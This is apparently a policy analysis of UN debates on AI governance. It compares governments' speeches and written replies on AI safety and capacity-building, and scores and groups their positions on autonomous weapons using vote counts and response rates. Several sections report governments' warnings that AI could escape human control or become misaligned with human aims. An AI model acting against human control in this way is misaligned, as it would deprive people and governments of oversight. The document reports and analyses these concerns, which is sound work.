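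Aneja and Gupta are more critical, objecting that the UN treats access to AI as desirable in itself and placed opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights in the order of themes. They also think too little of the meeting and the panel's report dealt with the companies and governments responsible for the harms under discussion. The first criticism is only partly fair to the co-chairs, who distinguished capacity from access. The second is hard to dispute, because none of the four points assigns a duty to a particular company or government.

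The next co-chairs represent South Korea and the small island state of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Delegates will have the panel's next annual report when they meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

### Why governments might put capacity first

One possible explanation for the ranking is that governments discount the danger, and some speeches fit this. Cambodia wanted governance to "enable this potential, not constrain it", and several ministers spent most of their three minutes on national strategies, broadband and data centres. According to the automatic transcript, the Group of Friends said it started from the premise that AI is safe, secure and trustworthy. If the transcript is right, the group assumed what a safety test is supposed to establish, although it also asked for an international framework on AI safety.

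Other governments argued that they need capacity to be safe. Lesotho said countries cannot regulate AI effectively or use it responsibly without skills, institutions and technical expertise. Cambodia was enthusiastic about AI, but its first request was for help building regulators' technical capacity. It also wanted governments to share information about new AI capabilities and cooperate on monitoring incidents. This last request resembles the Advisory Body's proposal for voluntary incident reports, which governments dropped in 2025.

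Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, developed the argument furthest while co-chairing the session on safety. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, she said that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence". The countries and companies with the most computing power have more influence over which risks testers measure, which languages they include and which institutions can certify a system as safe. A country without that computing power has to accept the results, even if nobody has tested the system in its language.

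She proposed that governments agree on a few basics before the 2027 meeting, including shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and testing in several languages. Countries could keep their own laws but use one another's evidence. The plan would both build capacity and improve safety, so the form's choice between the two boxes could be artificial.

Judging by most of their speeches, developing countries are more likely to see capacity as a condition of safety than to discount the danger. But governments hoping for money have an incentive to present their requests as safety measures. Many also asked for electricity, data centres and general digital skills, which would help people use AI whether or not anyone had checked it first. A fund that spent most of its money on computing could increase the use of AI faster than regulators learned to supervise it.

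Capacity also helps more with some dangers than with others. Trained regulators can reject a biased welfare system, test a medical translation tool or protect children from a harmful chatbot. But part of the panel's warning was about methods of control that not even the richest countries and companies have yet. Malawi could train every regulator it needs and still depend on foreign developers to work out how to control their most advanced systems.

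## Catastrophic risk in speeches to the UN

A few governments have warned in speeches to the UN that people could lose control of AI. China, Ecuador and Mozambique did so when the Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023, and Israel and the United Kingdom did so in the General Assembly that September. Most other speakers have focused on disinformation, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. Many more governments have called for human control of weapons, which is a separate concern.

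### The first Security Council meeting on AI

The United Kingdom chaired the Council in July 2023 and called a meeting for 18 July. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (2023) gives the theme as AI's "opportunities and risks for international peace and security" and mentions a concept note to guide the discussion. This guidance was much looser than the Global Dialogue's questionnaire. The official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), contains speeches by all fifteen members, António Guterres and two outside experts.

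One of the experts, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave the strongest warning. Speaking personally, he said that AI carries "a risk of causing human extinction" in both the near and the long term, and argued that nobody had yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. Guterres said AI's own creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more restrained. He compared AI development to building engines "without understanding the science of combustion" and asked governments to invest in ways of testing the systems.

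China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said humankind must have the ability to "press the pause button at critical moments". In the official record, he is asking for a safeguard, though out of context the phrase sounds like support for a halt to AI development. He wanted governments to evaluate AI throughout its life cycle and set up warning systems so that "risks beyond human control do not occur". He also wanted to keep the technology from "running away from us like a wild horse".

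Zhang did not say who would press the button or what would count as a critical moment. He wanted countries to set AI rules that suited their own conditions, and he accused certain developed countries of obstructing other countries' technological progress. A pause button that each government controls under its own rules would be of limited use against a dangerous system running in another country.

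Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, said it was right to be cautious about a technology that might no longer be safely controllable. He said some models had shown abilities beyond "the understanding and control of their creators", which created "the potential for catastrophic outcomes". He recommended the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which a student enchants a broom and cannot make it stop. He also described AI models as machines that programmed and improved themselves in a continuous loop, which overstated what the systems of 2023 could do.

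Gonçalves was more careful about existential risk. He called for a treaty to govern and monitor AI "in the event that credible evidence emerges" of such a risk, without asserting that it already existed. Many governments could accept that condition, but, as the Scientific Panel pointed out three years later, clear evidence may arrive too late. Negotiating a treaty takes years, and Gonçalves did not say what governments should do in the meantime.

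Ecuador raised what AI researchers call the alignment problem. Its ambassador described this as making sure that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us", and compared it to the questions that faced Einstein and Oppenheimer. Ecuador wanted a legally binding framework for AI. It also spoke of an "existential challenge", but was referring to robots in warfare.

Two other speeches are harder to classify. Albania noted that some people, "more alarmist" than others, had warned of risks to civilisation, and agreed that the rapid development of a technology nobody fully grasps raises serious questions. Brazil gave a "very stern warning" about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction. It mentioned software that can design new poisons within hours, and said that linking AI to nuclear weapons would put our common future at risk. The catastrophic harm Brazil described would come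 from people using AI, so Brazil belongs with the three governments above only under a broad definition.

Brazil also thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a security matter, because AI's peaceful uses would probably have a greater effect on societies. It preferred to discuss AI in the General Assembly, where every country has a seat. A government can therefore say little about AI's dangers in the Security Council because it thinks they should be discussed elsewhere, even if it takes them seriously.

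The United Kingdom, which had called the meeting, mentioned "risks to humanity" only in passing and did not warn about loss of control. Its speech began with medicine, productivity and climate change, then turned to disinformation, strategic stability and the danger that AI could help states or armed groups seek weapons of mass destruction. The UK wanted AI to be open, responsible, secure and resilient, and announced that it would host a summit on AI safety that autumn.

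The United States listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses as risks. It promoted its proposed declaration on military AI and voluntary guidelines for companies. It did not respond to what China and Mozambique had said about control, although its demand that no state use AI to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people" may have been aimed partly at China.

Russia doubted that the subject belonged in the Council. It called attempts to link AI in general to threats to peace "somewhat artificial" and said experts would need years to establish what the risks were. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, had put the question to an AI system and said its answer supported his view. The answer he read out supported him less than he claimed, because it listed powerful cyberweapons, weapons that use force without direct human involvement, and disinformation.

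Guterres had welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI, modelled on institutions such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Russia opposed any oversight body that stood above states, but ended its speech by saying that no AI system should threaten "the moral and intellectual autonomy of human beings". It evidently saw some danger in AI's influence over people, but wanted governments to deal with that danger at home or in specialised forums.

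### The general debate of September 2023

World leaders open the General Assembly's annual session with a general debate, in which they can raise any subject. At least 13 governments talked about AI in 2023. Guterres recalled that when he brought it up in 2017, only two other leaders used the term.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave one of the starkest warnings, of AI-driven wars on an "unimaginable scale" and of "an even greater threat", that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". He called on the leading nations to address these dangers quickly and together, despite their competition, but proposed no treaty or institution. He then spent longer on the benefits he hoped for, including precision farming, clean energy and the end of scarcity.

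Netanyahu also said that a handful of nations would lead AI's development and that Israel was already one of them. His appeal to the leading nations therefore included Israel among those deciding what to do, but left out most UN members.

The British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said the main risks of "frontier AI", the most capable systems, would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He pointed out that leading companies openly aim to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in every way, and that some of their staff thought it was only a few years away. He added that the creators of frontier AI cannot explain or predict everything it does.

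Dowden nevertheless rejected the pause that some experts had requested earlier that year. "I do not believe we can hold back the tide," he said, because companies and countries were already racing one another. He wanted governments to develop rules alongside the technology, rather than afterwards as they had in the past. But competition that is too strong to allow a pause may also prevent safety rules that slow companies down.

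Dowden spoke only two months after the British speech in the Security Council, which had not mentioned misalignment or superintelligence. British policy may have changed over the summer as the safety summit approached, or the two speakers may have been addressing different audiences. Either way, someone who read only the July record would have underestimated how seriously the government took the risk.

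Malta took the opposite line. It dismissed the prediction of catastrophe but supported regulation for other reasons. Its speaker complained about media headlines on "the machines taking over" and urged leaders to use AI for the public good and "not fear it as a coming catastrophe". He described six Maltese pilot projects in areas such as healthcare and traffic management. He also said that AI needed global action and that failing to cooperate "isn't really an option". In the Security Council in July, Malta had warned of "significant risks that demand our attention" and asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law.

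Most of the other speakers were concerned with harms closer to hand:

- Chile's president described schoolboys who had used AI to make pornographic images of a classmate.
- Italy feared that machines would replace human intellect, with devastating effects on jobs.
- Barbados worried about fake news, and observed that the climate crisis was taking up all the oxygen.
- Spain offered to host the headquarters of a future international AI agency.

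President Joe Biden came a little closer to the question of control. He wanted to make sure that "we govern this technology", and not the other way around, and to protect citizens from AI's "most profound risk". He did not name that risk. He may have meant loss of control, but surveillance or manipulation would fit his words equally well.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit that both British speakers had announced took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also recognised that developers might lose control of such models because the models were not aligned with human aims.

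Eight of the fifteen countries that had spoken in the Security Council in July were among the 28 signatories: Brazil, China, France, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the eight had used the word "catastrophic" in the Council, and only China had warned about losing control of AI in general. Mozambique and Ecuador, which had given the other two warnings, did not sign, so China was the only country that had both raised the danger in the Council and accepted the word "catastrophic" by signing.

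A government that endorses a declaration agrees to wording that others drafted, perhaps in return for a sentence it wanted elsewhere in the text. It may not consider the danger important enough to mention in its own speeches, which need nobody else's agreement. But its officials must approve every word of a declaration, so the declaration is good evidence that a broad group of governments, including China and the United States, considered catastrophic harm a respectable concern in 2023. It is weaker evidence that they gave it much priority.

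Like the speeches, the declaration was not binding. The 28 countries could also agree on the word more easily than the whole UN could have, since the UN includes Russia and many governments with other priorities.

### The Council in December 2024 and September 2025

The United States chaired the Council's AI meeting on 19 December 2024. The experts who spoke were much more optimistic than Yi Zeng had been. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk". He expected AI to surpass human intelligence eventually, but thought such systems would "do our bidding and remain under our control". Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, mainly asked for public investment in research and for wider access to computing power.

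The UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024) again records speeches by all fifteen members, but only South Korea clearly warned about losing control of AI. It said that future threats could come both from people who abuse AI and from "AI being out of human control". It called this a "potentially boundless threat" and hoped to meet it with "borderless cooperation". It did not explain how a system might escape control. Most of its speech was about responsible use, shared principles and the summits it had hosted.

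Slovenia called AI both "an existential threat" and the greatest opportunity, a description it credited to Guterres. Its examples were cyberattacks, disinformation, terrorist propaganda and reports that AI was being used to identify targets in Gaza. These harms are serious, and some were already happening, but none threatens humanity's survival. Counting speeches that use the word "existential" would include Slovenia's and leave out South Korea's, though South Korea's warning was closer to what AI researchers usually mean by the term.

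Russia said the members could surely agree that "we must not allow AI to dominate human beings and human values". This may count as a second warning, but Russia did not develop it. It spent most of its time on American sanctions, trade rules and the technological gap between countries, which it considered one of the main threats. It also repeated that the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI.

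The governments that gave warnings in July 2023 were less specific this time. China still wanted AI to be "under control" but did not mention a pause button, and it said people should not let fear "paralyse our progress". Mozambique's foreign minister discussed disinformation, crime and terrorism but did not repeat her deputy's warning about catastrophe. Ecuador spoke of "uncontrolled development", meaning development without adequate regulation. It was interested in an international panel, like the one on climate change, that would forecast what AI could do next.

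The United Kingdom acknowledged that AI could escalate conflicts, but spent more time on peacekeeping, medical diagnosis and its funding for research in Africa. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, warned about hackers, repressive governments and malfunctioning weapons that might start a war by accident. He also wanted the Council to help set and "eventually enforce" international norms on AI. Nine months later, under a new administration, the United States rejected global governance of AI in the same chamber.

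South Korea chaired that later meeting, on 24 September 2025. According to the UN transcript, it had sent members a concept paper six days earlier. The meeting was an open debate, so states outside the Council could take part. It continued through two further sittings, recorded in the United Nations' *(resumed) Open debate of the Security Council* and *(Resumption 2) Open debate of the Security Council*. The announcement named generative AI, decision support systems and AI-enabled weapons. Two of these three subjects were military, which probably led many speakers to focus on human control over the use of force.

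*United Nations' ‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, a press summary by UN staff, reports that speakers saw AI as a "double-edged sword" that "could also pose an existential threat to humanity". This may be a smaller change from December than it sounds, because the summary ties the threat to the misuse or weaponisation of AI, especially by armed forces, and attributes the warning to speakers in general. It doesn't show that every government in the debate warned of extinction, or that those that did were thinking of AI acting against its users' wishes.

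### The Global Dialogue in July 2026

Scientists and UN officials again used stronger language than governments at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. In his opening speech, Guterres said that institutions built for machines that follow commands "are not ready for machines that decide". He warned that "some lines, once crossed, cannot be uncrossed" and that this might be the last generation able to set the terms on which people and machines live together.

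His proposals were less dramatic. According to the United Nations transcript, he asked for common baselines and testing methods for the most advanced systems, but gave much more detail about protecting children. He proposed a pledge under which companies would test any AI system that children can use, prevent it from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person. He also wanted AI companies to disclose how much carbon, water and land they use. Such requests are probably easier to support because governments can act on them without settling whether AI might one day escape human control.

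Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, compared AI with nuclear technology. She said people had deliberately slowed the development of nuclear energy because of the danger of nuclear weapons, and that the world no longer had the luxury of time. Her comparison could also support slowing AI down, but few of the governments that spoke in Geneva called for that.

Kawamori interviewed four people involved in the meeting beforehand for *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. The phrase in the title came from Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the Scientific Panel, who said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". He also said that AI was approaching or surpassing human abilities in many domains. LeCun's reassurance to the Council in 2024 had rested partly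 on the claim that the AI of the day could not really reason or plan, so his argument was already weaker by the time of these interviews.

The two ambassadors who chaired the Dialogue answered differently. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia worried that AI in the wrong hands could be used for coercion and propaganda, and that developing countries could fall behind. Egriselda López of El Salvador spoke about gaps in infrastructure and skills. As co-chairs, they had to represent governments with very different priorities, so their caution may reflect their role more than their own countries' views.

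Among governments, Eswatini came closest to Bengio's concern when it spoke of AI growing outside human authority. The European Union named more familiar dangers. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said AI would develop "perhaps faster than any of us realize", the United Nations reports. That is a reason to prepare for surprises, though he did not connect it to catastrophe.

### Speeches compared with written replies

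Several governments that gave strong warnings in speeches wrote to the UN in much milder terms:

| Government | Warning in a speech | View in writing |
|---|---|---|
| China | People must be able to pause AI at critical moments (2023) | A weapon that nobody can stop has one of five features that make it unacceptable |
| Israel | Self-taught machines could eventually control humans (2023) | States should not stigmatise the technology (2025) |
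| South Korea | AI itself could get out of human control (2024) | Too much attention to risk would stifle innovation (2025) |
| United Kingdom | AI could surpass people and fail to share their aims (2023) | AI may force decisions at machine speed (2025) |

China was the most consistent of the four. It stressed the ability to stop a machine in both its speech and its paper to the expert group on autonomous weapons, although the paper covered only weapons. The British reply also dealt with a problem of control, but a much narrower one than controlling superintelligence.

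The gap is widest for Israel and South Korea. South Korea made its two statements only months apart. A government can fear a boundless threat and still think it too early for binding rules, as South Korea did, but the two statements give very different impressions of its government when read separately.

This is partly because the 2025 consultation asked only about military AI, and partly because speeches and submissions come from different parts of government. A prime minister addressing the UN can speculate about machines ruling people, while a ministry that buys military software has reasons to avoid language that might later restrict its purchases.

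Speeches also require little of governments. Netanyahu's warning did not commit Israel to anything, and Dowden had a summit to promote. Yet both could have served the same purposes by talking only about cyberattacks or jobs, as many leaders did, so their choice to raise loss of control is informative. Mozambique's warning is perhaps the hardest to explain as self-promotion, because the country had no leading AI industry or summit to promote. A single speech may still reflect the interests of one minister or speechwriter. A government's concern is easier to trust when different officials repeat it in different forums, and easier still when they attach a proposal that would require the government to give something up.

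## How the positions group together

Most governments that wrote to the UN about autonomous weapons in 2024 wanted a treaty. Eight opposed one, all of them nuclear-armed states or American allies, and about a fifth took neither side. Only a quarter of the world's governments wrote, and few of those were African. Governments group differently on civilian AI, where a country's wealth seems to matter more than its military interests.

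### Turning replies into numbers

To compare the replies, we can score each government on six yes-or-no features: whether it wants a binding instrument, prefers the weapons convention as the forum, wants a standard of human control, is open to a new UN process, ranks capacity-building first, and mentions catastrophic risk. A yes scores 1, a partial yes ½ and a no 0. We leave the cell blank if there is no evidence either way.

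The table shows scores for Austria, Brazil, Australia and China. The first four rows draw on the replies in the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report and on Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), which summarises 49 governments' replies. Automated Decision Research belongs to the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which favours a treaty.

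| Feature | Austria | Brazil | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a binding instrument | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Prefers the weapons convention | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Wants a human-control standard | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Is open to a new UN process | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranks capacity-building first | – | – | – | – |
| Mentions catastrophic risk | – | 0 | – | 1 |

Several of these scores are judgements. China gets ½ for a binding instrument because it would consider a ban only on the weapons it calls unacceptable, and only after states had agreed on definitions. It gets ½ for human control because it wrote that AI should always remain under human control but proposed no standard for weapons. Austria's reply called for negotiations without naming a forum, but Austria gets 1 for a new UN process because it had introduced the General Assembly's resolution on the subject.

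Brazil supported talks under the weapons convention but wanted to explore "all avenues of negotiation", so it gets ½ for preferring the convention. A year later, it was still active in the expert group while pursuing a binding instrument (Brazil, 2025).

The last two rows are mostly blank. The UN has not published which governments ranked capacity-building first in 2026. Brazil and China both spoke in the Security Council in July 2023, where only China warned about losing control of AI in general. Austria and Australia did not speak at that meeting, and scoring them 0 would treat silence as disagreement.

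The distance between two governments is the sum of the differences between their scores, divided by the number of features on which both have a score. Austria and China differ by ½, 1, ½ and 1 on the first four features. That adds up to 3, and 3 divided by 4 is 75%. The other distances on the same four features are:

| | Brazil | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 12.5% | 100% | 75% |
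| Brazil | | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Australia | | | 25% |

We form groups by joining the closest governments first. This pairs Austria with Brazil and Australia with China. The average distance between the two pairs is 81%, so it makes sense to keep them separate.

Australia's place is secure, but China's depends on the two partial scores. If we round both down to 0, China becomes identical to Australia. If we round both up to 1, China differs from Australia and Austria by 50% each but from Brazil by only 37.5%, so it joins the treaty advocates. Yes-or-no scoring would therefore put China in one group or the other without showing how close the decision was.

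A missing answer also changes China's distance from other countries. If we decide that its sentence on human control is too general to score and leave the cell blank, its distance from Austria rises to 83% (2½ divided by 3) and its distance from Australia falls to 17%. If we score the cell as a no instead, the distances are 87.5% and 12.5%.

Brazil and China are the only pair we can also compare on catastrophic risk. Adding that feature raises their distance from 62.5% to 70%. However, Brazil warned the Security Council about combining AI with weapons of mass destruction. If we count that as a mention of catastrophic risk, the distance falls to 50%.

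The choice of features also affects the distances. Two of the first four features concern the forum, and a government that prefers the weapons convention will usually oppose a new process, so this method counts one disagreement almost twice. Without the fourth feature, the distance between Austria and China falls from 75% to 67%. Ideally, two people would score the replies separately and discuss any cells they scored differently.

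### The groups on weapons

By a count of the summaries, 30 of the 49 governments supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and 11 were undecided or set conditions. Automated Decision Research counts 35 supporters, presumably because it includes joint documents from groups of states.

The 30 treaty advocates include nearly all the Latin American governments in the wider debate, several European ones, and small states such as Fiji, Kiribati and Malawi. They disagree about where to negotiate. Malawi wanted the General Assembly to consider starting negotiations in 2024, and Costa Rica wanted an open mandate within the UN. Chile, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the Philippines preferred to negotiate a new protocol under the weapons convention, where any opponent can veto it.

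The eight opponents were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They mostly defended existing law and wanted to keep the subject in the expert group. They disagreed about human control. The United Kingdom called for it, while the United States thought it would obscure the real problems.

Australia, Russia, South Korea and the United States get the same scores on the first four features, so the distance between them is zero. Yet only Russia blocked the agenda of the November 2026 review conference, and delegates identified Russia and the United States as the main obstacles to a negotiating mandate. Governments rarely write that they intend to obstruct, so we can identify states that block or delay only by what they do in meetings.

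SafeGround (2025), an Australian campaign group, accuses a "small handful of states" of abusing the consensus rule. It also criticises Australia for insisting that the weapons convention is the only place for talks. If Australia opposes every forum where other states have no veto, it can contribute to delay without vetoing anything itself.

Development-first states want rules that leave developing countries free to acquire and use the technology. Argentina wrote that no measure should limit a state's right to develop or buy autonomous technology, and Egypt asked for capacity-building. Both supported a weapons treaty, but India, which stressed the technology's potential to reduce poverty, opposed one. We therefore can't infer much about a government's view of a treaty from its concern for development.

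The 11 governments in between were Bosnia and Herzegovina, Canada, China, Finland, France, Greece, Italy, Serbia, Singapore, Sweden and Switzerland. Several supported the two-tier approach but left its legal form open. Finland, for instance, would accept either a political or a legal instrument if the countries that make and use these weapons joined.

China, India and Pakistan are hard to place for different reasons:

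- China wanted to keep talks in the weapons convention, as the defenders of existing law did. But it saw considerable uncertainty about whether that law was adequate, while the United Kingdom saw no gap.
- India gets almost the same scores as Australia, with a distance of 12.5% if we give it ½ for human control. The scores hide its reasons, which had more to do with access to technology and countries' differing security needs.
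- Pakistan wanted a treaty and human control but considered the expert group the most appropriate forum. It is exactly 50% from both Austria and Australia, and only 25% from China.

Pakistan's result shows most clearly why relying on the average is risky. Pakistan proposed a detailed list of prohibitions and is far more committed to a treaty than China is. A researcher who cares more about the legal form than the forum should give legal form more weight, which would move Pakistan towards Austria.

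### Do the groups match on civilian AI?

Without individual governments' answers to the 2026 questionnaire, the comparison has to use speeches. The table covers eight governments whose views on both subjects are fairly clear:

| Government | Weapons treaty, 2024 | Civilian AI, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Under conditions | UN-based governance and equal access |
| Germany | Yes | Safety built in by developers |
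| India | No | Capacity gaps closed first |
| Malawi | Yes | Investment in energy, computing and skills |
| Pakistan | Yes | A global fund for capacity |
| South Korea | No | Active role in the Global Dialogue |
| United Kingdom | No | UN help with evidence and principles |
| United States | No | No global governance |

Governments' positions on civilian AI are a poor guide to their positions on autonomous weapons. India agrees with Malawi and Pakistan about AI capacity but opposes the weapons treaty that they want. The United Kingdom and the United States both defended existing law on weapons, but only the United States rejected global governance of civilian AI.

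The countries that advocate a treaty also disagree among themselves. Germany and Malawi both want rules for autonomous weapons, but Western and developing countries were broadly divided over the Scientific Panel's independence.

Countries' interests probably explain much of this. A weapons treaty would restrict the armed forces most likely to use autonomous weapons, so their governments have the most to lose. On civilian AI, a government without computing power or trained staff has a reason to put capacity first, regardless of its army. India has a strong army and large development needs, which would account for its place in both groups. Eight governments chosen because their views are clear cannot prove this explanation, but they do show that a government's position on weapons is an unreliable guide to its position on civilian AI.

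According to CSIS, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, speaking in the Security Council, called existential risk an "ideological fixation". The United States therefore gets a 0 for catastrophic risk in 2025, meaning that it rejected the concern. Most governments that didn't mention the subject should get a blank.

### Published classifications

Researchers have classified governments' positions on autonomous weapons mainly by reading their statements. In 2020 Human Rights Watch surveyed countries that had discussed the subject publicly since 2013. It recorded whether each country supported a ban and human control, and tracked attendance at eight meetings under the weapons convention. This approach can include governments that spoke only once and never sent a written reply, but it mixes statements from different years and occasions.

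The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* groups countries by their replies in the 2024 UN report and places Israel, Russia and the United States among those that want to regulate autonomous weapons through existing law. This grouping matches their scores on a binding instrument. According to UBC's *The Future of Warfare*, the article covers positions from a pre-emptive ban to continued development under existing rules.

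*Because We Take Our Values to War*, by de Silva de Alwis, has the most ambitious sample. Her research assistant developed a coding matrix to evaluate every UN member state's position on autonomous weapons across several categories. Only about a quarter of the 193 members replied in 2024, so the matrix needs other evidence for the rest, and some of its entries will be more reliable than others.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) sorts the civilian AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union into three types, based on hand coding of each document's tone and its attention to safety and risk. "Development champions" treat AI mainly as a source of growth, "governance advocates" put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine strong ambitions for development with real attention to governance.

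This sample helps fill a large gap, since Egypt is the only one of the 13 countries that sent its own reply about autonomous weapons in 2024. The types also suggest that "development-first" is too broad a label for African governments, since some of them emphasize regulation. But governments write national strategies for citizens and investors as well as diplomats, so a strategy may not match what the same government would tell the UN.

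Other researchers find the groups with a topic model, software that sorts texts by the words or meanings that tend to occur together, without a list of features chosen in advance. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes an early study that used one to cluster 12 national AI strategies by their priorities. Leadership in AI was a prominent theme in those strategies, probably because of when governments wrote them. Another study in the same review compared policies from China, the European Union and the United States and found that their priorities differed significantly.

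*Mining United Nations General Assembly Debates* (2024) applies the method to more than 10,000 speeches from 193 countries, which is almost every government. But the speeches end in 2022, before the consultations on AI began, and cover every subject on the UN's agenda.

Topic models are better at finding subjects than positions. Brazil and the United States both used the phrase "meaningful human control" in their 2024 replies, Brazil to support it and the United States to explain why it avoids the term. Software that compares only vocabulary could group the two replies together. A person reading them would not make that mistake, although a reader can have other biases and takes much longer.

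### Who did not reply

The 49 individual replies in 2024 came from 48 of the UN's 193 members and from Palestine, an observer state. That is a response rate of about 25%. In the 2025 consultation on military AI, 31 states replied, or 16%. The 2024 rate varied greatly between the UN's regional groups:

| Regional group | Members | Replies | Response rate | Supported a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
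| African | 54 | 3 | 6% | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 19% | 5 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 5 | 22% | 2 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 11 | 33% | 11 |
| Western European and others, including the United States | 29 | 19 | 66% | 8 |

Western governments sent 40% of the replies from UN members but make up 15% of the membership. They were less likely to support a treaty than African or Latin American governments, so the replies may understate support among all members.

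If each region's silent members had answered in the same proportions as those that replied, support would rise from 60% of members to about 70%. This estimate is rough because three African replies represent 54 countries. Governments that care strongly about a treaty may also be more likely to reply, in which case the silent ones would be less supportive than their neighbours that replied.

Income made a similar difference to the reply rate. The World Bank classified about 60 UN members as high-income at the time, and 24 of them (40%) replied. Only two of the 26 low-income countries (8%) replied, Malawi and Sierra Leone. A small foreign ministry may have one official for all of disarmament, so a missing reply could reflect a shortage of staff more than a lack of interest.

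Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states replied (all except North Korea), compared with 22% of other states. Of those eight, only Pakistan clearly supported a treaty. The replies are therefore a good source on the governments that could do most to weaken a treaty, but not on the countries where others might use the weapons.

The 2024 replies leave out one of the more important sceptics of a binding instrument, Türkiye, which makes and exports armed drones but did not reply that year. Two years later, it wanted the record to state that the expert group's work was not a step towards such an instrument.

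### Joint statements and votes

The response rate also depends on how we count joint statements. In the UN's 2024 report, 43 states (22% of members and observers) had individual entries. Including the two joint replies raises the total to 60 (31%). Klare and Liang write that the report summarises the views of 73, which would be 37%.

Joint statements let a government appear in the record without writing anything itself. Of the 22 Ibero-American countries behind one joint reply, 11 sent no reply of their own, including Bolivia, Colombia, Portugal and Uruguay. The joint text came from a summit in March 2023, nine months before the General Assembly ordered the consultation. It is fair evidence that the 22 countries supported a treaty then, but it does not answer the UN's question about how to deal with particular concerns.

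Including regional bodies increases the count further. ECOWAS, a bloc of West African states, submitted a communiqué calling for a binding instrument. Counting all 15 of its members would raise the African response rate from 6% to 31%, although Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had already announced they were leaving.

A joint text can also hide differences among its signatories. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper on behalf of 44 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. Twenty of these states had not replied individually in 2024. The other 24 included firm treaty advocates, such as Austria, and states that had left the legal form open, such as Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. They could all sign because the paper also left the legal form open, so scoring every signatory as a treaty supporter would miss the main difference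 between them.

Votes cover far more governments than consultation replies do. On resolution 78/241, 167 of the 193 members (87%) voted or abstained, more than three times the share that replied to the consultation the resolution ordered. But governments could only vote yes, vote no or abstain on the whole text, so one that wanted an immediate ban and one that wanted only a report could both vote yes.

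Sponsors can also weaken a resolution to gain votes. Stop Killer Robots says a few "highly-militarised states" narrowed the 2024 resolution before it passed. If so, its 166 votes in favour partly reflect its limited demands. A larger majority for a weaker text does not necessarily mean that support for a treaty is growing.

Governments sometimes explain their votes, which can reveal objections that the vote count doesn't show. Brazil (2023) explained its votes on both autonomous weapons and cluster munitions. It complained that the treaty on cluster munitions had loopholes that favoured countries with advanced arms industries. A vote alone would not show whether a government with such reservations thought a text went too far or not far enough.

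Sponsoring a resolution signals stronger support than voting for it, because a sponsor publicly takes responsibility for the text. The 2025 draft resolution on autonomous weapons listed 21 sponsors. Seven, including Belgium, Kazakhstan and Tonga, had sent no individual reply in 2024, so the list adds some governments to the core of the treaty camp. Switzerland was also a sponsor, although its 2024 reply had called for an international instrument without committing to a binding one.

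## How positions have changed

Few governments have reversed their positions on AI or autonomous weapons since 2023. The clearest exception is the United States, which led a General Assembly resolution on safe AI in 2024 and rejected global governance of AI a year later. Most other changes are in emphasis, and some disappear when we compare a government's answers to the same question in the same forum.

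### Votes on autonomous weapons

Member states vote on the autonomous-weapons resolution twice, first in the First Committee and about a month later in the full Assembly. In the full Assembly, yes votes rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024. The online forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* compares these two figures, which appear to show a clear gain in support.

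The committee votes show no such gain. WILPF UK, the British branch of a women's peace organisation, reports 164 yes votes for 2023 in *Excellent News! First UN resolution on Autonomous Weapons Systems has Passed*. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* gives 161 for 2024. The total fell to 156 in 2025, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and rose to 163 the following year, according to its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

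| Year | First Committee (yes–no–abstain) | Yes share in committee | Full Assembly (yes–no–abstain) | Main step in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 93% | 152–4–11 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 91% | 166–3–15 | Two days of talks in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 92% | 164–6–7 | Completion of the expert group's elements, "with a view to future negotiations" |
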